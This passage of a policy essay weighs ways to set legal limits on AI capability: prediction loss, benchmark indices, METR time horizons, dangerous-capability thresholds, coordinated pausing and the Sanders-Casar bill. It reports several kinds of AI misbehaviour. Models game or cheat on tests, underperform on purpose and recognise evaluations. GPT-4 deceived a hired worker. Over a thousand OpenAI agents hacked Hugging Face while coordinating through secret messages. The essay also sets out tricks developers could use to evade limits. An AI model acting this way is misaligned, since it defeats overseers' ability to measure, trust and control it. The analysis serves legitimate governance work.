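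A shared test would still not stop a developer from making its model look worse than it is. Developers normally want a low loss, but under a limit they would benefit from a high one. Kaplan warns that a company could shift the measured loss by changing how it sets up training or formats the test. Ivanov gives the extreme example of a model that never outputs the letter Z, which has infinite perplexity but could be arbitrarily capable.

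A subtler version might be enough to get under a limit. A developer could train a model to always put 6% of its probability on a meaningless token, then use software to discard that token whenever the model produced it. The loss would rise by −ln 0.94, or about 0.06, so a model at 0.70 would look like one at 0.76, but the product would work as before. An inspector who could examine the full list of probabilities would catch this easily, but might not notice if the developer had moved some useful text from pretraining to a later stage.

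Until there is a shared test, each company could report its progress against its own earlier models, which is what Mowshowitz most wants to see at first. A company could also promise not to reduce its loss by more than a set amount from its current best. That would work as a temporary measure, but it would permit different levels of capability at different companies and let the leading company keep its lead.

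### Advantages over a compute limit

Prediction error captures efficiency gains that a compute count misses. In a comment quoted on Mowshowitz's blog, Don't Worry About the Vase, Tenobrus says these gains seem to account for a large part of the acceleration in AI research. Tenobrus, who works at METR but was speaking personally, therefore considers perplexity a much better measure for pacing than compute alone, but doubts that it is exactly the right one.

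Suppose a company finds a training method that needs half as many operations to reach any given loss. Under a compute limit, it could spend the saved operations on training a better model. Under a loss limit of 0.80, it would still have to stop at 0.80, so the method would only save it money. Better data has the same effect. Regulators would have to keep lowering a compute limit to account for better pretraining, but not a loss limit.

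A loss limit is harder to apply before training, because nobody knows the exact loss in advance. But developers can estimate the loss from smaller runs, measure it during the main run, and stop when it reaches the limit. This makes a loss limit more practical than a test of the finished model, which might reveal a forbidden ability only after the developer had created it.

The rule would also have to specify when the model is tested. A company could stop "pretraining" just short of the limit and continue training under another name, such as the K2 Team's "mid-training". The limit should therefore apply to the lowest loss the model reaches at any stage.

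Compute is still easier for outsiders to check, because they can't measure a model's loss without access to the model. A rule could combine the two measures. Any training run above a certain amount of compute would require an independent loss test, and the result would determine whether training could continue.

### Gains after pretraining

Loss says little about what reinforcement learning adds. Pachocki acknowledges that chain-of-thought reasoning makes models much more capable without reducing their perplexity. Kaplan makes this the first of three objections to using loss as a limit, and compares OpenAI's published losses with the models' scores on Anthropic's internal capabilities index:

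| Model | Loss | Anthropic's index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss, but o1 scores 15.5 points higher. The Rupture Brief attributes the gap to training after pretraining. GPT-4.5 has the lowest loss of the models compared, but scores only 10 points higher than GPT-4o. A rule against models with a loss below 0.88 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, the most capable model in the table.

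Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet also had nearly the same loss, but their index scores were 130, 133 and 140. These examples are strong evidence against using loss to rank finished models, but loss may still be useful for comparing base models. Kaplan calls it an excellent research tool that can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining.

Mowshowitz similarly considers perplexity a good candidate for one measure among several, and "highly useful", but says it misses "at least half the picture". Ivanov's test gives some support to that rough fraction. It covered 19 open-weight reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026, with 8 billion to 1 trillion parameters. Ivanov fitted a model that predicted each one's score on a public capabilities index from its release date and its base model's loss. Among models with the same loss, scores rose by 6.9 points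 a year, compared with 13.3 points a year for the best open-weight models overall. The first rate is 52% of the second, with a 95% confidence interval of 35% to 75%.

If the same were true of the leading companies, a cap on loss could slow progress by about half at most. Ivanov is unsure that it is, especially since a cap would leave companies only post-training and longer computation at answer time to improve their models. They would put more money into both, so progress might well slow by less than half. Kaplan expects companies to scale up reinforcement learning if only pretraining is limited, and thinks this "may be a more dangerous path".

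Kaplan and Pachocki disagree less than this might suggest, because Pachocki also wanted limits based on other measurements. Kaplan would also track a model's overall capability after all its training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. Anthropic plans to share data on these with OpenAI and others. A loss limit could then restrict the strength of the base model developers start from, while limits based on tests of the finished model restrict what they turn it into.

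## Capability measured by benchmark scores

A benchmark is a set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. A limit on a finished model's benchmark scores can capture what post-training adds, which a limit on loss mostly misses. The simplest version would name one benchmark and one score, such as 50% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, Epoch AI's collection of mathematics problems.

A limit on general capability needs a broad measure. The AI Futures Project suggests a combined score such as the Epoch Capabilities Index, perhaps with more weight on risky skills like automating AI research. The best-known alternative is METR's time horizon, which expresses a model's ability in hours of human work.

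### The Epoch Capabilities Index

One benchmark can separate models only over a narrow range. An early language model and one several years newer may both score 0% on FrontierMath, while two strong models of different ability may both get nearly everything right on WinoGrande, an old test of common sense. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe the method behind the index, which links benchmarks through the models that took more than one of them. It assumes that a model m will get this score on a benchmark b:

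score(m, b) = σ(α_b × (C_m − D_b)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^−x)

C_m is the model's capability. D_b is the benchmark's difficulty, the capability a model needs to score 50%. The slope α_b measures how sharply scores rise with capability, and it is steep when the tasks are about equally hard. A program adjusts all these values together until the predicted scores are as close as possible to the real ones. Ho and colleagues used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. They set WinoGrande's difficulty to 0 and its slope to 1, because the scale has no natural zero or unit.

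On that scale, GPT-4o has a capability of 1.77, o3 has 2.51 and GPT-5 has 2.65. Suppose a new benchmark has a difficulty of 2.5 and a slope of 4. The predicted scores are:

- GPT-4o: σ(4 × (1.77 − 2.5)) = σ(−2.92) ≈ 5%
- o3: σ(4 × (2.51 − 2.5)) = σ(0.04) ≈ 51%
- GPT-5: σ(4 × (2.65 − 2.5)) = σ(0.60) ≈ 65%

GPT-5 scores 14 points higher than o3 on the new benchmark, but the formula predicts a gap of only one point on WinoGrande. The formula also gives a model's capability from its score. If another model scored 80% on the new benchmark, its capability would be 2.5 + ln(0.8/0.2)/4, or about 2.85. Its results on other benchmarks would imply somewhat different values, and the program would choose the value that best fits all the results.

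Epoch AI rescales the index so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150, and requires at least four benchmark results per model. It reports that the highest score has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024.

A law could not simply adopt a number from this index, because Epoch AI recalculates every score when it adds new results, and a model's score can change without a new test. The law would have to specify one version of the index or define the limit relative to a named model. Someone would also have to choose the benchmarks, and that choice affects the ranking. According to Ho and colleagues, splitting a benchmark into two similar halves has roughly the same effect as doubling its weight.

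### METR's time horizons

A time horizon is easier to explain to a legislator. METR collects tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and pays skilled people to do them while being timed. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times of successful attempts. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reports that METR had no usable human times for 29% of the 228 tasks in the suite it used until mid-2026, and relied on an expert's estimate for those.

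Each model attempts each task several times. METR (2026) then fits a curve for the chance of success:

p = σ(β × (ln h − ln t))

Here t is the time a human needs for the task, and β describes how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The 50% horizon is h, because a task with t = h gives p = σ(0) = 50%. The 80% horizon is h × (1/4)^(1/β), which can be far shorter. Claude Opus 4.6 had a 50% horizon of about 12 hours but an 80% horizon of little more than one hour. An eight-hour limit would have stopped it if applied to the 50% horizon but allowed it if applied to the 80% horizon, so the rule has to state the success rate.

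The horizon is based on how long tasks take people, not how long a model can work unattended. Models usually finish these tasks several times faster. A model's chance of success also varies among tasks as long as its horizon, rather than being even on each one. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

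*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 20 November 2026) presents METR's latest results, which show time horizons doubling about every 3.6 months. The longest was about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. On METR's coding and optimisation tasks, models usually match or beat the skilled people who attempted the same tasks.

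METR also finds capability increasingly hard to measure. The new tests include open-ended work, which people have to judge. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A 27-hour horizon therefore doesn't mean that a model can do whatever a researcher does in 27 hours.

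Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares benchmark-based estimates of time horizons with data on work inside OpenAI and Google. At 80% success, the estimated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam derived the estimates from capabilities-index scores, so they are not METR measurements. A large gap is still plausible, because METR's tasks are self-contained and have clear success criteria, while ordinary research depends on colleagues, context and judgement. A limit could still use the horizon to rank models, but it would be much harder to justify a particular number of hours as the point where danger begins.

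### How error moves the limit

In its analysis of the older suite, METR found that the confidence interval for a horizon estimate often extends by a factor of two in each direction. The top of such an interval is four times the bottom. That is two doublings, or 7.2 months of progress if horizons double every 3.6 months.

Suppose governments limited models to a horizon of 32 hours. To be confident that no model exceeds the limit, they would have to stop any model with an estimated horizon of 16 hours. To be confident of a breach before acting, they would have to wait for an estimate of 64 hours. A developer would get from an estimate of 16 hours to one of 64 in 7.2 months, longer than the pause that the 2023 open letter requested.

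The interval can be much wider for the strongest models. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for the Opus 4.6 estimate. The gap between those two figures is about 13 months of progress at the current rate. The new, longer tasks should narrow the interval, but how long people take to complete tasks is also uncertain. METR found that 80% of its expert estimates fell within a factor of four of a task's true length.

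Errors in the human times affect all models to some extent, so comparisons between models are more reliable than absolute values. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalyses the data and finds that a systematic error as large as the usual spread between people would shift horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. A limit of, say, twice the horizon of a named older model on the same tasks would therefore be better than a fixed number of hours, although it would lose some of the plain meaning that makes time horizons attractive.

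The capabilities index has somewhat narrower intervals. For o1-mini, Epoch AI gives a 90% interval of 133.0 to 138.0, or about 4.3 months of progress at 14 points a year. The interval for o1 is equivalent to 2.4 months. Using more benchmarks reduces random error, but not the error from choosing the wrong ones.

Equal increases on a scale may also represent different gains in ability. Nguyen and Fithian reanalysed METR's results for 26 models and found that tasks that take people 2 to 30 minutes were almost equally difficult for AI. Moving from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than moving from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Nobody knows whether difficulty is similarly uneven among tasks that take people weeks. If governments raised a limit by one doubling at a time, some doublings might permit far larger gains in ability than others.

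A rule on the speed of progress would have to detect changes in the trend, which is even harder. Ho and colleagues simulated a sudden doubling in the rate of progress, and their method detected it within two to three months under moderate noise. It also falsely detected an acceleration in 38% of simulations that contained none. Real data can be ambiguous too. IFP notes that Anthropic's own benchmarking put its Mythos models on a new, higher trend, while Epoch AI's showed no recent speed-up as of August 2026. A rule that slowed companies down whenever progress accelerated would have applied on Anthropic's figures but not on Epoch AI's.

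### Tests that models outgrow

The best score on FrontierMath's Tier 4 was about 5% when Epoch AI launched it in July 2025. GPT-5 Pro reached 13% and GPT-5.4 Pro 38%. In September 2026 GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6%, and OpenAI announced in *GPT-6 Astra* that the model had saturated the test, meaning that almost no problems were left to solve.

A saturated benchmark still works for some limits. GPT-6 Astra is clearly above a limit of 50% on Tier 4, and so is any better model. But governments could not use Tier 4 to set the next limit, because a successor can gain at most 2.4 points, however much better it is. This is a serious problem for plans with a series of limits, such as Pachocki's. Benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years, according to Epoch AI, so a long-lasting rule would regularly need new benchmarks.

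METR's older suite was also running out of hard tasks. Only 5 of its 228 tasks took people 16 hours or longer, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, and METR warned that it could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. When a model succeeds at nearly every task, the estimate of its horizon depends on assumptions about tasks it hasn't been given. For example, *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* first estimated a horizon of 150 minutes when the model answers without writing out its reasoning. The estimate fell to about 19 minutes when the analysis added ten imaginary sets of longer tasks and assumed the model would always fail them.

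Harder tests are expensive to make. Timing two people on each of fifty 32-hour tasks would take 3,200 hours of skilled work, even if every attempt succeeded. The capabilities index reduces the problem by linking old tests to new ones, but it still needs some benchmarks that the best models have not yet mastered. The difficulty of those benchmarks is the hardest to estimate because few models have done well on them. The index is therefore least reliable near the frontier, where a limit on new models would have to be set.

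### Preparation, tools and budget

A developer can raise a model's score by training it on the test or on similar tasks, without improving it as much at anything else. Epoch AI sees some evidence that developers of open-weight models do this more aggressively than other developers do.

It is hard to tell from a score whether a developer's access to benchmark problems has helped its model. OpenAI funded FrontierMath and has access to 28 of the 48 Tier 4 problems, while Epoch AI withholds the other 20. If that access had helped GPT-5.4 Pro, the model should have done better on the 28. It solved 25% of them and 55% of the withheld ones, according to Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*. On the easier tiers, it solved 52% of the problems OpenAI can access and 42% of the withheld ones. Neither difference was statistically significant, so the results don't show that the access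 helped, but tests this small could easily miss a modest effect.

A few tasks can greatly change a benchmark result even if nobody has trained on them. Opus 4.6's time horizon fell from about 12 hours to 7 hours 11 minutes when METR excluded the public tasks. Almost all of the drop came from a handful of optimisation tasks. Anthropic said it had not trained on them, and METR thought the high scores looked legitimate. Both calculations were reasonable, but a ten-hour limit would have stopped the model only if the public tasks were counted.

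Scores also depend on how the tester runs the model. GPT-5 Pro solved six Tier 4 problems in OpenAI's web app and six in Epoch AI's usual set-up, for a total of eight different problems, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*. If a rule had set a limit of 15%, the model would have been under it on either run alone, at 13%, but over it on the two combined, at 17%. The gap can be far larger. OpenAI reports 99.9% for GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3, a test of unfamiliar puzzle games, but the test's maintainers report 63%, according to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*. A rule has to specify the software around the model, the computing budget and the number of attempts, because otherwise a developer can report whichever legitimate result is lowest.

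Models sometimes find ways to pass a test without doing the task. METR uses software to search for such cases, has several people check them, and corrects the scores. Even so, in June 2026 it could not give a robust time horizon for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Metavert presents this as a case of a model cheating. A model may also recognise that it is being tested and behave differently than it would in ordinary use. If it deliberately does worse, its score will understate its ability, even if the developer never intended this.

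### Mathematics, coding or the average

Even with perfect tests, someone would still have to decide which abilities to limit. Epoch AI publishes separate indices for mathematics and software engineering, on the same scale as its general index, and gives the example of a model that scores 160 in mathematics but only 155 overall. The table starts with that example and adds two more invented projects, with a limit of 158 in each case.

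| Project | Mathematics | Software | General | Which limit stops it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model for finding proofs | 160 | 149 | 155 | Mathematics |
| Coding agent | 151 | 162 | 156 | Software |
| Broad assistant | 157 | 157 | 159 | General |

Each limit stops one project and allows the other two. The broad assistant's general score can be higher than either of its specialist scores because the general index also includes other kinds of tests, on which it does better.

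Real models are uneven in similar ways. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models scored higher than expected from their overall capability on a coding benchmark and lower on a benchmark for identifying where photographs were taken, while Google's Gemini models tended to show the reverse. According to noze, GPT-6 Astra came last on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge, in the same tables that showed it saturating other benchmarks.

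The software limit would restrict the coding agents that companies earn money from, but it would still miss part of the danger from automated AI research. Research also requires choosing good questions and noticing misleading results, which is where METR found models weakest. The limit could stop a model that writes excellent code but has poor research judgement, and permit one that writes adequate code and has good judgement, even though the second might contribute more to building a successor.

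The case for limiting AI's mathematical ability is mostly indirect. Finding proofs is not dangerous in itself, and a limit would delay results that mathematicians want. Pachocki treats recent breakthroughs in mathematics as a sign of what may soon happen in AI research, but mathematical ability can be a useful sign without being the right thing to prohibit. Mathematical ability and AI research ability might also stop improving together once developers had a reason to improve one without the other. Mathematics and programming have both advanced quickly partly because software can check the answers, which makes them well suited to reinforcement learning. Epoch AI cautions that the acceleration it found in those fields may not extend to work that is harder to check.

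A limit on the general index would be the most natural reading of "more powerful than GPT-4", but it would let a company trade one ability for another. A developer close to the limit could neglect images and general knowledge and focus on coding, which would keep the model's average down while making it more useful for AI research. Epoch AI itself warns that a highly specialised model may get a low general score despite being very capable in its field.

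Governments could instead stop any model that exceeded any one of several limits. This would catch all three projects in the table, but each added test would increase the chance of stopping a permitted model by mistake. If each of five independent tests had a 10% chance of doing so, the chance that at least one did would be 1 − 0.9^5, or 41%. Governments could require a second test before acting, which would take longer, or raise each limit, which would miss more models that should be stopped.

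They would also need a rule for missing scores. Epoch AI calculates a model's index for a field only if the model scores between 5% and 95% on at least two benchmarks in that field. A model that exceeded 95% on all of them would therefore have no index score. A sensible law would count such a model as having crossed the limit.

### Better tests and better access

The usual way to keep models from training on test questions is to keep the questions secret, and the AI Futures Project wants regulators to use some secret tests. The tasks would need regular replacement, like the hidden text for a loss test, and companies and foreign governments would have to trust results they could not reproduce. Secrecy also mainly protects against scores that are too high, but a developer facing a capability limit would want a low score. It could make its model worse at a whole type of task without having seen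 the questions.

To detect deliberate underperformance on benchmarks, the AI Futures Project would briefly train the model on relevant tasks, which should reveal hidden abilities. It would also have AI auditors search the company's research records for signs that staff had taught the model to underperform. Both methods seem promising, but they need much more access than an ordinary benchmark, including permission to train a copy of the model and to read confidential work.

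A law could give a government laboratory that access. IFP proposes a budget of at least $84 million a year for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US government's AI testing body. Outside testing currently depends on what evaluators can manage and what companies permit. METR needs at least one to two weeks per model and had no published horizon for Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 or GPT-5.5 when it listed the gaps. A two-week delay is short, since the frontier horizon would grow by only about 9% in that time. It would be a bigger problem if evaluators could not show their evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative in studying how much AI was speeding up the company's research. A government could insist on seeing such material, but a rival government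 asked to observe the same limit would still have to take the result on trust.

A laboratory can test a model only once it exists, so it may discover that the model exceeds a capability limit only after building it. It could reduce this problem by testing intermediate versions every few weeks during post-training and stopping the run early. The safety margin would have to cover measurement error and progress between tests.

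The AI Futures Project would mostly have regulators use benchmark scores to decide when to change the share of compute that companies may spend on research. If the index were wrong by three points, companies might get somewhat too much or too little compute for research, and regulators could correct the share after the next round of tests. Under a hard limit on scores, the same error could let a prohibited model through or stop a lawful one. Benchmarks are accurate enough to guide adjustments to the share, but too uncertain to be the only test of whether a model is legal.

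## Capability defined by dangerous abilities

Under a dangerous-capability threshold, a developer must stop or add safeguards if its model shows a specified harmful ability, such as being able to help someone build a weapon. Many people prefer this to a limit on general skill, which would also stop models with harmless abilities, such as finding proofs.

This approach has a political advantage, since people who disagree about AI in general can agree that nobody should sell help with making smallpox. But it assumes that developers can hold back the harmful ability while general skill keeps rising. They may be able to do this for some biological knowledge. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) removed texts relevant to biological threats from the pretraining data of models with 6.9 billion parameters. The models still did about as well on unrelated tests, and did not recover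 the missing knowledge even after further training on 300 million tokens of such text. Hacking is harder to separate because it uses the same skills as ordinary programming. Pachocki's chart links large advances in cybersecurity and mathematics to the same fall in prediction error, which suggests that a developer who wants one will usually get both.

### From a threat to a duty

A company gets from a fear to a rule in four steps. It describes how someone could cause severe harm, states what a model would have to do to make that much easier, chooses tests for the ability, and commits itself to an action if the model has it. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, in the version of April 2025, has a biology threshold at its "high" level and a cybersecurity threshold at its "critical" level that work roughly like this:

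| Step | Biology, "high" | Cybersecurity, "critical" |
|---|---|---|
| Threat | Someone with only basic training makes a known biological weapon | A model breaks into well-defended critical systems |
| Threshold | The model gives such novices meaningful help beyond what the tools of 2021 offered | With tools but no human help, the model finds unknown flaws in many hardened systems and writes working attacks |
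| Typical tests | Questions about laboratory problems; trials of novices with and without the model | Hacking puzzles; attacks on simulated company networks |
| Duty | Add safeguards before release and protect the model from theft | Halt further development until the company has specified adequate controls |

The link between threshold and test is the weakest. Testers can't ethically ask novices to make a pathogen, so they use harmless substitutes. A model that does badly on all of them, even when performing at its best, is probably below the threshold, but one that does well may not be above it. When OpenAI released its ChatGPT agent in July 2025, it applied the "high" biology safeguards as a precaution, though it said it had no definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe harm.

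That was a reasonable decision because a false alarm about safeguards does fairly little harm. Some biologists have legitimate requests refused. A false alarm about a halt could idle a company's main project for months, so its managers will want much stronger evidence, which the tests may not provide. A threshold that works well for triggering safeguards can therefore be a bad one for triggering a pause.

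The cybersecurity duty also ends once OpenAI has specified adequate controls, and OpenAI decides what is adequate, so development can continue on a model above the threshold. Other companies have made similar promises. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence* (2026), from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, quotes Meta's pledge to "stop development" and a 2023 commitment by Anthropic to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" if its safeguards fell behind. The office's claim that none of the companies has taken meaningful steps to back up these promises is too sweeping, because OpenAI paused training after the Hugging Face incident. However, OpenAI itself chose the length and terms of that pause.

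### Coordinated pausing

A company that pauses alone may only hand the lead to a rival. *Coordinated pausing*, a 2023 Centre for the Governance of AI paper by Alaga and Schuett, proposed that all frontier developers pause work on similar models when one model fails a set of tests for dangerous abilities. The failed model's developer would stop training and selling it and any similar models. The other developers would hear of the failure, pause their own similar models, restrict access to those already on sale, and stop publishing related research. Alaga and Schuett were less certain that developers should stop doing the research. Work would resume after the developers had studied the ability and met a safety threshold.

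The paper describes four versions of the scheme:

| Version | How it would work | What exists in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary | Each developer decides, under public pressure | Published pledges and at least one pause by a single company |
| Agreed | Developers commit to one another to pause under stated conditions | Proposals for common limits, but no binding agreement |
| One auditor | A single body tests several developers' models, and all of them pause if any model fails | Outside evaluators that test several companies' models but cannot order a pause |
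| Legal | The law requires tests, and a pause if they find a dangerous ability | Disclosure duties in California; testing duties in the EU |

California has adopted some measures that would support a legally required pause, but has not required the pause itself. Besides its disclosure duties, SB 53 protects employees who report violations, according to the California Legislature. Alaga and Schuett had suggested a whistleblower programme as one way to detect companies that skip their tests. But legislators addressed opposition to the bill by removing a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030, according to the California State Assembly. The European Commission can ask a developer to withdraw a model and can fine it for refusing. The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, sponsored by Senator Josh Hawley, would go further by barring the release of advanced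 models that have not gone through a federal evaluation programme. The bill was still in committee in mid-2026.

Competition law is a particular obstacle when developers agree to pause together, because rivals who jointly withhold products can look like a cartel. An independent auditor reduces this problem because the companies don't have to deal with each other directly. If developers test their own models, the one that searches most thoroughly for dangerous abilities is the most likely to have to stop its work, which rewards shallow testing. A shared auditor can reduce this incentive by giving every developer the same tests.

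"Coordinated Pausing", by Alaga and Schuett, leaves open what counts as failing, which models are "similar" and which research is "related". In a survey it cites, 93% of 51 experts agreed that companies should pause if they find sufficiently dangerous abilities, but this is easy to agree with when "sufficiently" is undefined. Similarity is easier to define. The paper mentions architecture, size, data and compute as possible criteria, but a rival could reach the same ability with a much smaller model. It would make more sense to give every frontier model the test that the first model failed, and pause those that also fail.

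### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

The broadest attempt to put dangerous abilities into law is a bill that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced on 23 September 2026. It combines three limits:

- a permanent ban on artificial superintelligence;
- a permanent ban on systems with a "superintelligence precursor characteristic";
- a temporary pause on advanced AI, which covers systems trained with at least 10^25 operations.

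The pause in Sen. Bernie Sanders's bill would last until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set rules, according to Stan (2026), in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*. Developers of advanced AI would then need a charter from the department. Violators could face up to 20 years in prison. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, writes that the bill is unlikely to pass in a Republican-controlled Congress.

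Sanders and Casar's bill counts a system as superintelligent if it exceeds human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks, or if it could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. Their earlier summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, published on 3 September, used a broader definition. It covered systems that "match or exceed" human performance across "a broad range" of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. Suppose a model beats people on 30 of 100 tasks, equals them on 40 and does worse on 30. It would probably meet the summary's definition but not the bill's, because it exceeds people on fewer than half of the tasks.

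Both versions leave open which humans to compare models with. Current models already outperform a typical adult on many written tasks, but they outperform the best specialist in each field on far fewer, especially in open-ended work. Including physical tasks would change the result again. A court could therefore reach opposite verdicts on the same model, depending on the comparison it chose.

The precursor ban matters more in practice because it would apply much earlier. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) quotes the bill as defining a precursor as any trait that "could lead to" superintelligence. It lists six, and one is enough. Nobody could develop, possess, fund or deploy a system that had it, even inside a company. Five of the traits appear in coverage by Reason and in Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders*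 (2026), and existing models meet most of them on a plain reading:

- **Automating or greatly accelerating AI research.** Claude already writes most of Anthropic's code. "Greatly" is open to argument, but the sponsors themselves say that today's models "can automate research to build smarter AI".
- **Getting around restrictions to hack into computers.** OpenAI's models did this to Hugging Face in July.
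- **Deceiving humans.** In a test before GPT-4's release in 2023, the model told a hired worker that it had a vision impairment, to get help with a puzzle meant to keep out bots.
- **Helping to design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons.** The answer depends on how much help counts and who receives it, which is what the company thresholds try to specify.
- **Modifying its own functions.** A coding agent that rewrites its own standing instructions might qualify. If the phrase means changing its own weights, most products would not.

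Reason, a libertarian magazine, concludes that the bill would outlaw AI that the leading companies already develop. That seems right, given the bill's wording. For example, a ban on any capacity to deceive people would cover GPT-4, even though the evaluators who tested it in 2023 judged that the versions they studied did not have dangerous capabilities.

The sponsors might accept much of this. Sanders wants to "hit the brakes", and a law that stops today's frontier models would do that. But stopping them fits badly with the rest of the bill. If current models are precursors, the temporary pause makes little difference to them, because the permanent ban would still apply when it ended. The department would then have few general-purpose models left to charter. Casar also told reporters that the bill would not pause all AI systems, and looked forward to "medical breakthroughs". A person who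 had only downloaded a capable open-weight model could possess a prohibited system.

The main fault is that "could lead to" sets no threshold. Even the ability to read could qualify, since no system would reach superintelligence without it. A workable version would state how much of a trait is too much, on which test, with which tools and compared with whom. Casar has since spoken of a "skinny bill" aimed only at AI that builds better AI, which would leave one trait to define instead of six.

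Other critics object more to the ban's permanence than to its definitions. *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* (Marcus, 2026) supports a new agency and is open to a pause lasting years, but opposes a permanent ban by one country. Marcus was responding to the bill's announcement, before the sponsors released the full text.

### An earlier pause defined by expected results

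The US government once paused part of virology in a similar way. In October 2014, after accidents with dangerous microbes at federal laboratories, it stopped new funding for "gain-of-function" experiments that officials could reasonably expect to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful to mammals, or better at spreading among them through the air. Scientists could still study natural viruses as long as nobody expected the work to have that effect.

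Useful work fell under the definition almost at once. MERS does not normally make mice ill, so scientists who wanted to test vaccines had to adapt the virus to mice. This adaptation makes the virus more harmful in a mammal, even if it poses little extra danger to people. The pause initially stopped 21 projects, and the National Institutes of Health (NIH) then exempted 10 of them, five on influenza and five on MERS. The government had let agency heads exempt research that was urgently necessary for public health or national security.

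Expectations can also underestimate danger. In 2016 NIH accepted that a project to combine parts of bat coronaviruses in Wuhan fell outside the pause, because nobody expected the hybrids to be more dangerous to people. It still told the grant holder, EcoHealth Alliance, to stop and report if a hybrid grew more than ten times as well as the original virus. In 2021 NIH said that EcoHealth had not promptly reported that mice infected with a hybrid became sicker, which EcoHealth disputed. NIH also said that the viruses were too distantly related to the one behind Covid-19 to have become it. The episode shows that it is useful to back up a forecast with a measurable threshold for stopping, but risky to rely on the people running the experiment to report when they reach it.

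In December 2017 the government replaced the pause with case-by-case review of research "reasonably anticipated" to create enhanced pandemic pathogens. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, found in 2023 that officials still had no standard for what that phrase meant.

An AI pause designed the same way would be harder to carry out. NIH paid for the experiments and could read a written plan for each one, while AI companies pay for their own. A virologist also proposes a particular change to a particular virus, whereas a frontier developer trains a model to be better at nearly everything and can reasonably anticipate that the next one will be better at hacking. If the pause restricted work based on its expected results, it would cover almost every frontier training run, and officials would spend their time on exemptions.

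### Three hard cases

Some abilities serve defence as well as attack. Finding software flaws, for example, helps maintainers fix them and attackers exploit them. Suppose a new model finds 1,000 serious flaws in widely used software. If only the maintainers can use it for three months and they fix 900, attackers who later get an equally good model will find 100 left. If building the model is banned instead, all 1,000 remain for the first country or criminal group that ignores the ban. For such abilities, restricting access may protect people better than restricting development. The United States moved in that direction in mid-2026, when OpenAI split GPT-5.6 into restricted tiers. But the dangerous model still exists under this approach, so someone might steal it, or it might misbehave inside the company.

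Defenders have less of an advantage in biology than in software, because vaccinating people takes longer than patching software. A strict limit on AI help with making pathogens is therefore easier to justify than one on help with finding software flaws.

A second difficulty is that an ability may appear only when a model has tools or works with many copies of itself. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reports that more than a thousand OpenAI agents took part in the Hugging Face attack. According to the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, they had found a way onto the internet and coordinated through secret messages, and OpenAI took nearly two weeks to notice. Testing one copy of the model with hacking questions would have revealed little about what the agents could do together. Similarly, the filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* could still use dangerous biological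 information supplied in the prompt, and a search tool could also supply it.

OpenAI's cybersecurity threshold explicitly allows for tools. But the tools keep improving after the test, and outsiders build many of them. A model could test below the threshold in January and reach it in June, with no change to its weights, because another company released better software for running it. Regulators would have to retest models already in use and leave a margin for tools that don't exist yet.

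The last case is an ability that nobody finds until after training. For example, a developer might test a model honestly in March and publish its weights in April, and in September a student might show that a little fine-tuning makes it a competent weapons adviser. The model had this potential all along, so a rule against possessing such a system would put everyone with a copy in violation on the day of the discovery. Reason notes that the Sanders-Casar bill would punish reckless as well as intentional violations, which should protect a developer who had tested carefully, but would less clearly protect one who kept running the model after the discovery.

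A fairer rule would judge the developer on the tests it ran in March and, from September, require it to restrict access, tell other developers and retest similar models. These duties only work while the developer controls the model. Nobody can recall published weights, which is why Alaga and Schuett want participants in their scheme not to open-source frontier models. A government that allowed open-weight releases near the limit would rely on the first round of tests to find every dangerous ability.

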